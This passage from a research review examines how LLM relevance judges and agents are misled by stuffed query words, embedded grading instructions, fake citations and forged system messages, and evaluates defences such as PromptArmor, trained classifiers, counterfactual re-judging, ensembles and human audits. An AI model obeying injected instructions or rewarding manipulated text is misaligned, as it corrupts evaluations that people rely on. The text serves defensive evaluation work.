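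Evidence about prompts that guard against injected instructions comes mostly from other tasks. Every prompt in Subramanian's comparison of judges warned the model to ignore claims about grading, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the warning helped. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two simple prompt defences on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. (The 2024 attack on judges came from a different team, whose first author is also called Shi.) Without a defence, at least one of four injected messages achieved the attacker's goal in 54.5% of cases. Placing delimiters around the untrusted text lowered this only to 51.5%, while repeating the user's request lowered it to 29.9%. The markers that some evaluators put around a web page therefore probably offer little protection. The basic prompt already restates the task after the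 passage, which may help a little more.

### Classifiers trained on altered passages

A classifier could remove altered passages before they reach any judge. Tamber and Lin trained two, both based on ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text. The training examples were ordinary MS MARCO passages and versions altered by query, keyword or sentence injection. The classifiers' training differed only in the sentence-injection examples, which used random web sentences for one and hateful sentences for the other.

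Each cell in the table gives two error rates, the first for the classifier trained on random sentences and the second for the one trained on hateful sentences.

| Collection | Clean passages flagged | Query injection missed | Keyword injection missed | Random sentence missed | Hateful sentence missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 2019 | 1.2% / 0.7% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.8% / 26.3% | 0.9% / 0.5% |
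| TREC DL 2020 | 1.2% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 24.8% | 2.2% / 1.6% |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.3% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 10.2% | 0.0% / 1.1% | 0.7% / 18.2% | 0.6% / 0.5% |
| FiQA | 3.2% / 12.6% | 0.6% / 3.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.8% / 12.9% | 0.9% / 0.4% |
| NFCorpus | 1.3% / 1.1% | 2.2% / 4.6% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.0% / 13.7% | 0.9% / 0.9% |
| SciFact | 1.0% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 11.6% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 0.8% / 12.2% | 0.7% / 0.8% |
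| TREC-COVID | 1.4% / 1.2% | 0.2% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 8.9% / 23.7% | 12.7% / 5.3% |

The classifier trained on random sentences did well nearly everywhere. Its main weakness was TREC-COVID, where it missed 9% of the random sentences and 13% of the hateful ones. The other classifier, whose training included no random sentences, missed 12% to 26% of them. It also missed 10% to 12% of the injected queries in Climate-FEVER and SciFact, which is harder to explain because both classifiers had the same training on query injection. In FiQA, a collection of online posts about finance, it flagged 13% of the clean passages. Tamber and Lin suspect that the coarse language in these posts looked like injected hate.

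Tamber and Lin conclude that classifiers are unreliable on unfamiliar text. The better classifier's results are more encouraging than this conclusion suggests, but the test was probably easier than real use. It covered only the kinds of manipulation found in the training data, and Tamber and Lin cite earlier work in which classifiers failed on other kinds. The inserted text also often came from a different source than the passage. A scientific claim in an ordinary web page, for instance, may stand out by its style alone. None of the altered passages contained instructions to a judge.

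Even a low false alarm rate causes problems in a large collection. At a rate of 1.2%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 106,000 of the 8,841,823 passages in MS MARCO. If 1,000 passages were stuffed and the classifier caught every one, fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged passages would be stuffed. In the newer TREC DL collection of 138 million passages, the same rate would produce about 1.7 million false alarms. Some of these passages might be real spam, which is common in web text, because Tamber and Lin counted every flagged passage in the original collection as clean. Deleting everything the classifier flags would remove relevant passages and make the collection less realistic.

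But a relevance judge only labels the passages that search systems return. In the sample of 4,222 passages that Alaofi and colleagues used, a 1.2% rate would mean about 51 false alarms. A person working at the speed of TREC's assessors in 1999, half a minute each, could check them in under half an hour. The rate might be higher for such passages, since they match the query better than a random passage does. Even so, a classifier seems more useful for choosing what people should check than for deleting passages automatically.

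### PromptArmor and injected instructions

PromptArmor uses a second language model, which may be the same model as the judge, as a filter:

1. The filter model reads the text and decides whether somebody has injected a prompt into it.
2. If so, the model copies out the injected part.
3. Ordinary software finds that part in the original text and deletes it. The copy may differ in spacing or punctuation, so the software matches the words in order and allows other characters between them.
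4. The remaining text goes to the model that does the actual work.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the filter, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, and the filter misjudged fewer than 1% of clean and contaminated texts. With the older GPT-3.5, 6.8% of attacks succeeded, and the filter wrongly flagged 11% of clean texts. Larger Qwen3 models also generally did better than smaller ones, so an evaluator who picks a small filter to save money may lose much of the benefit.

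Those attacks were attempts to make an agent do something its user had not asked for, such as sending money. A stuffed query contains no such order, and the filter's original instructions give it no particular reason to flag text stuffed in this way.

Vo and colleagues applied PromptArmor to relevance judging on TREC DL 2022. They tested query variants and distractor text as well as instructions and query phrases. GPT-OSS-20B produced the query variants by rewording the query. Distractor text resembles a natural passage on a similar subject but doesn't answer the query. For the lentil query, it might describe how people in different countries season lentils.

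The table gives the false positive rate and then the false negative rate. From the third row on, the figures are averages over the eight languages of the added text.

| Added text | GPT-OSS-20B, no filter | GPT-OSS-20B, filter | Qwen3-32B, no filter | Qwen3-32B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (paper's table) | 22% / 3% | Not reported | 26% / 3% | Not reported |
| Nothing (paper's text) | 19% / 5% | Not reported | 23% / 3% | Not reported |
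| Instruction | 31.1% / 2.6% | 20.4% / 5.4% | 47.5% / 0.6% | 28.9% / 3.6% |
| Query phrase | 28.0% / 3.5% | 19.5% / 5.4% | 34.3% / 2.1% | 28.6% / 3.3% |
| Query variant | Not reported | 19.9% / 5.4% | Not reported | 27.9% / 3.6% |
| Distractor text | Not reported | 20.9% / 6.0% | Not reported | 31.6% / 3.3% |

The filter worked well against embedded instructions. English instructions had misled GPT-OSS most often, and the filter cut its false positive rate on them from 69% to 25%. Russian instructions had misled Qwen most often, and its rate on those fell from 62% to 28%. A filter that only looked for suspicious English words such as "ignore" could not have caught the Russian instructions, and Vo and colleagues argue that nobody could maintain such a word list for every language.

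### Whether the filter misses query phrases

Vo and colleagues state that PromptArmor mostly fails to detect query phrases, because language models don't usually regard them as injected prompts, but their table doesn't fit this claim. With PromptArmor, GPT-OSS's false positive rate for query phrases was 19% to 21% in every language, no higher than the table's 22% for unaltered passages. Qwen's average rate fell from 34% to 29%, which removed between half and two thirds of the increase caused by the phrases, depending on which baseline is correct.

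Vo and colleagues also modified PromptArmor to look for injected queries, and report that this version removes nearly all direct injections. They don't say which version produced the table. If it was the modified one, the table and the claim about the original filter could both be right.

The original filter may instead have left the query in place but deleted other text. Vo and colleagues inspected its output and found that it sometimes removed or changed legitimate parts of a passage when there was no clear injection. A passage with less text would probably tend to get a lower label, which would reduce false positives even if the stuffed query survived. It would also make the judge miss relevant passages more often, and false negatives did rise for both models, from 3.5% to 5.4% for GPT-OSS and from 2.1% to 3.3% for Qwen.

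However, successfully removing the query would have a similar effect, because an injected query also raises the labels of relevant passages and so hides some of the judge's ordinary misses. For GPT-OSS, the filtered results almost match the baseline given in the paper's text (19% and 5%), which is what a perfect filter would produce. The paper's table gives a different baseline (22% and 3%), and compared with that one, the filter seems to have made the judge stricter than it was on clean passages.

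Running the filter on unaltered passages would resolve much of the uncertainty about it. Vo and colleagues left that part of the table blank because there was no attack to remove. But most passages in a real evaluation are unaltered, so the missing figures would also be the best measure of how much harm the filter does.

### Query variants and distractor text

Vo and colleagues regard query variants and distractor text as harder to defend against than instructions, but the evidence for variants is thin. After filtering, variants led to about as many false positives on average as the original query phrases did. English variants led to slightly more than English query phrases, at 32% against 29% for Qwen and 23% against 21% for GPT-OSS. The paper gives no unfiltered rates for variants, so a low rate after filtering could mean that the filter caught them or that they had little effect on the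 judge even without it.

Distractor text has a clearer effect on Qwen, whose false positives reached 35% with English distractors. Since this text contains neither an instruction nor a copy of the query, a filter has little to detect. Some of these false positives are debatable. Adding a few sentences about seasoning lentils to the tram passage makes it partly about lentils, so a score of 1 would be defensible. Vo and colleagues checked by hand that the distractors were not relevant, but they don't report whether the false positives were 1s or higher.

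Deleting text also changes what the label means. If PromptArmor removes an advertisement from a good answer, the judge grades a passage that no searcher will see. That is fine for an evaluator who wants to know whether the page contains an answer, but one who wants search systems to avoid manipulated pages would need to record the deletion and lower the grade separately.

PromptArmor also needs at least one extra model call per text. An evaluator could check each passage for instructions once and reuse the result for every query. A check for query text stuffed into a passage depends on the query, so it would need a new call for every query-passage pair.

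### Judges that reason before they answer

In tests by Alaofi and colleagues, asking GPT-4 for an explanation made it much harder to mislead with query words. Newer models that can reason at length before answering might be more resistant still. Tamber and Lin left such models to future work, and nobody seems to have published a study that compares the same relevance judge with and without reasoning when it rates stuffed passages.

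The closest experiment used pairs of chatbot answers rather than search results. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched reasoning on and off in small Qwen3 models and measured how often the verdict stayed the same after they inserted a misleading sentence. When the sentence claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict 87% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it. When the sentence was an irrelevant one about volunteering at an animal shelter, the model gave the same verdict 89% of the time without reasoning and 94% with it. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because the researchers ran the models with a fair amount of randomness.

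Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation with this model, and accuracy on the difficult chat questions rose from 60% to 79%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the same questions with or without reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee resistance to embedded instructions. In Vo's experiments, English instructions badly misled GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, although Vo and colleagues don't report how much reasoning they allowed. Subramanian raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on one benchmark from 66% to 84% by turning reasoning on. With reasoning off, injection had reversed most of the model's correct verdicts, but Subramanian did not repeat that test with reasoning on, which would have been the most informative comparison in the study. With reasoning on, the model also took about two minutes per judgment on a laptop, so 10,000 labels would take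 nearly two weeks.

A judge may also resist overt instructions but still trust false evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning almost never obeyed Subramanian's injected notes. In a separate test on existing data, adding fake citations to an answer changed roughly 30% of the verdicts of every ordinary language model Subramanian tried, including Opus. Keyword stuffing is arguably closer to a fake citation than to an instruction, since it imitates something good passages often have. Stuffed query words may therefore still mislead a judge that rarely obeys injected notes.

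Splitting the judgment into specific yes/no questions may help too. In Subramanian's tests, this reduced the effect of the note to the evaluator on all but one of the easily misled decision models. But for DReX-Max, which had resisted the note completely, it raised the share of verdicts reversed by a forged system message from 5% to 22%. The criteria-based prompt that Vo and colleagues used applies a similar idea to relevance, but they combined its results with those of UMBRELA's prompt.

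### Asking again with a false answer

Another defence is to change an input that should change the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, tested this on judges that compare a submitted answer with the correct one. The judge assesses each submission twice, the second time with a false answer such as "Penguin" in place of the correct one. An honest submission should pass the first time and fail the second. If a submission passes both times, the system reports an attack.

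The attack resembles query injection because the submission only slightly rewords the question. On 600 questions from six datasets, GPT-4o accepted 95.8% of these submissions and o1 accepted 99.8% without a second check. The second check caught nearly all of them, but it also lowered the share of correct answers that GPT-4o accepted from 97.8% to 94.7%. With Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 89% to 20%, which makes the method useless for that model.

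The high attack rates are partly due to the prompt, which tells the judge to accept any input that "aligns with the question", as a reworded question arguably does. The second prompt explicitly tells the judge to output a 1 for a rephrased question. The experiment therefore mostly shows that strong models can recognise a restated question when told how to treat one.

Relevance judging usually has no correct answer to replace, but an evaluator could replace the query. If the tram passage contains an order to give a high grade, it should also get a high grade for a query about car insurance, which would expose the order. This check would miss a passage stuffed with a query about lentils, because those words would not raise its grade for car insurance. To detect stuffing, the evaluator could delete any exact copy of the query from the passage and have the judge grade it again. A large drop would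 suggest that the grade depended on the copied query, although deleting an honest heading might cause a smaller drop. No one seems to have tested either check on relevance labels, and each would roughly double the number of calls to the judge.

The same is true of training a model to ignore instructions in the text it is judging. Shi and colleagues left one such method, SecAlign, out of their comparison because the trained models performed poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack. This was largely because they had become worse at following instructions. The loss might be smaller for a relevance judge, which has a much simpler task than an agent.

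### Gullibility tests before use

The remaining safeguards are proposals. Researchers have studied parts of some of them, but no one appears to have measured whether they keep manipulated passages from distorting comparisons of search systems.

The gullibility test is the easiest safeguard to adopt because it needs no new human labels. Alaofi and colleagues propose using such tests alongside the usual measures of agreement, and Yu and colleagues call for diagnostic tests before models replace human assessors.

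If none of 50 altered passages misleads the judge, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, using a 95% confidence limit. With 300 passages and no failures, the limit is about 1%. The evaluator has to test the exact combination of model and prompt that will produce the labels, because GPT-4's results depended so much on the prompt.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends validating model judges again at regular intervals, because companies change and retire their models. It also proposes an annual competition that would accept search systems, model judges, and methods for altering documents as entries. Human assessors would check the resulting labels. Such a competition could provide the experiment that is still missing, one that combines altered documents, many judges and a full set of systems. No results from one seem to have appeared yet.

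### Hidden, rotating and multiple judges

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* advises campaigns such as TREC not to reveal which model and prompt they use for judging. This would make it harder for a participant to rewrite an answer until the judge gives it full marks. Secrecy would help less against simple keyword stuffing, which requires no knowledge of the judge. The WaterlooClarke team also climbed UMBRELA's ranking without using UMBRELA's prompt.

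Secrecy also conflicts with another aim of the same paper, which is to make the best judge from the proposed competition open source so that other researchers can use it. Organisers could perhaps keep the judge secret until the submission deadline and then publish it, but they would need a different judge for the next round.

Rotating judges makes it riskier to tailor a system to one of them, but the labels have to remain comparable. GPT-4 was far more lenient than GPT-4o with the basic prompt, so if GPT-4 labelled one system's passages and GPT-4o another's, the first system would have an unfair advantage. An evaluator could avoid this by using the same judge for all of a query's passages and changing judges between queries. Scores from different years would still not be comparable if the judges changed.

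The paper also recommends using several judges for every passage. For systems built on language models, it suggests a majority vote that excludes any judge related to the system under test. This is mainly a precaution against models favouring systems related to them, and how well it would work against stuffed passages depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

If three judges each accept 26% of stuffed passages, GPT-4's rate on random words with the basic prompt, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will accept about 17%. If the same passages mislead all three, the vote will still accept 26%. If one judge is never misled and the other two err independently, the vote will accept about 7%, while the resistant judge alone would accept none. Adding weaker judges to a resistant one may therefore make the results worse.

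Different models are unlikely to make independent errors. Tamber and Lin checked which altered passages misled the retriever BGE-large, the reranker MonoT5-large and the judge GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave a 3 to some passages containing an unrelated sentence, and many of these also ranked first with BGE-large, MonoT5-large or both. If such different kinds of model share mistakes, chatbots with similar training probably share even more.

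If an ensemble took the lowest label instead of the majority label, one resistant judge would be enough to keep a stuffed passage from being labelled relevant. But the strictest judge could then reject relevant passages on its own, so false negatives would rise. The TREC 2025 ensemble would be a good place to compare these rules, but its organisers have not published a test with stuffed passages.

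### Human audits

People can check a sample of the model's labels, as Microsoft's assessors did every week for Bing. A random sample is good for estimating the overall error rate but poor at finding rare manipulation. A sample of 200 passages has a 13% chance of containing no stuffed passages if 1% of all passages are stuffed, and an 82% chance if 0.1% are.

Checking the labels most likely to be wrong would be more efficient. Yu and colleagues showed that the model's own confidence is little help in finding them. A better starting point might be passages that received a 2 or a 3 and contain an exact copy of the query, which software can find easily. Some of these will be legitimate pages that use the query as a heading, so a person would still have to judge them. This search would miss reworded queries, so the evaluator should also keep a random sample to find out what the search misses.

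Auditors should make their own judgment before they see the model's label. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* cites experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to agree with it even when it was clearly wrong. Tired assessors may also approve everything. The paper proposes mixing in some deliberately wrong labels and rewarding people who notice them. If an auditor misses most of these, their approval is weak evidence that the other labels are correct.

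### Gold questions and junk grades

Crowdsourcing projects have long used a similar precaution called gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed in with the ordinary work. A worker who gets too many wrong is probably careless or guessing, so the project can discard their labels.

Gold questions have a somewhat different purpose when a model does the labelling. Fatigue and hourly pay don't affect a model run at temperature zero, so there is less reason to check for lapses of attention. Its mistakes are more systematic, and ordinary gold questions would miss many of them, as kappa does, because few ordinary passages are stuffed. The gold set would have to include stuffed passages and embedded instructions whose correct label is 0. Every batch of labels would then include a small test of whether such text misleads the model, and a sudden rise in errors could reveal that the provider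 had changed the model. The effect of this routine on the quality of model labels is untested.

A junk grade lets assessors flag a bad page instead of only calling it irrelevant. In the early 2010s, assessors for TREC's Web Track could mark a page as junk if it seemed useful for no reasonable purpose, which covered spam. The four-grade scale that most relevance judges use has no such option, so a correct judge gives a 0 to both a keyword-stuffed page and an ordinary page on an unrelated topic. If the judge mistakenly grades the stuffed page as relevant, the label doesn't show that the page looked suspicious.

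Tamber and Lin's rule about harmful material resembles a junk grade, but it still combines everything in one number. A separate yes/no question about whether the passage seems written to influence its grade would keep that information apart from the relevance label. It would also let a judge report that a passage contains both a good answer and spam, which a single junk grade doesn't allow. The question might make some judges more likely to treat honest pages as manipulative when they repeat a query in their headings, so a test would have to include many such pages.
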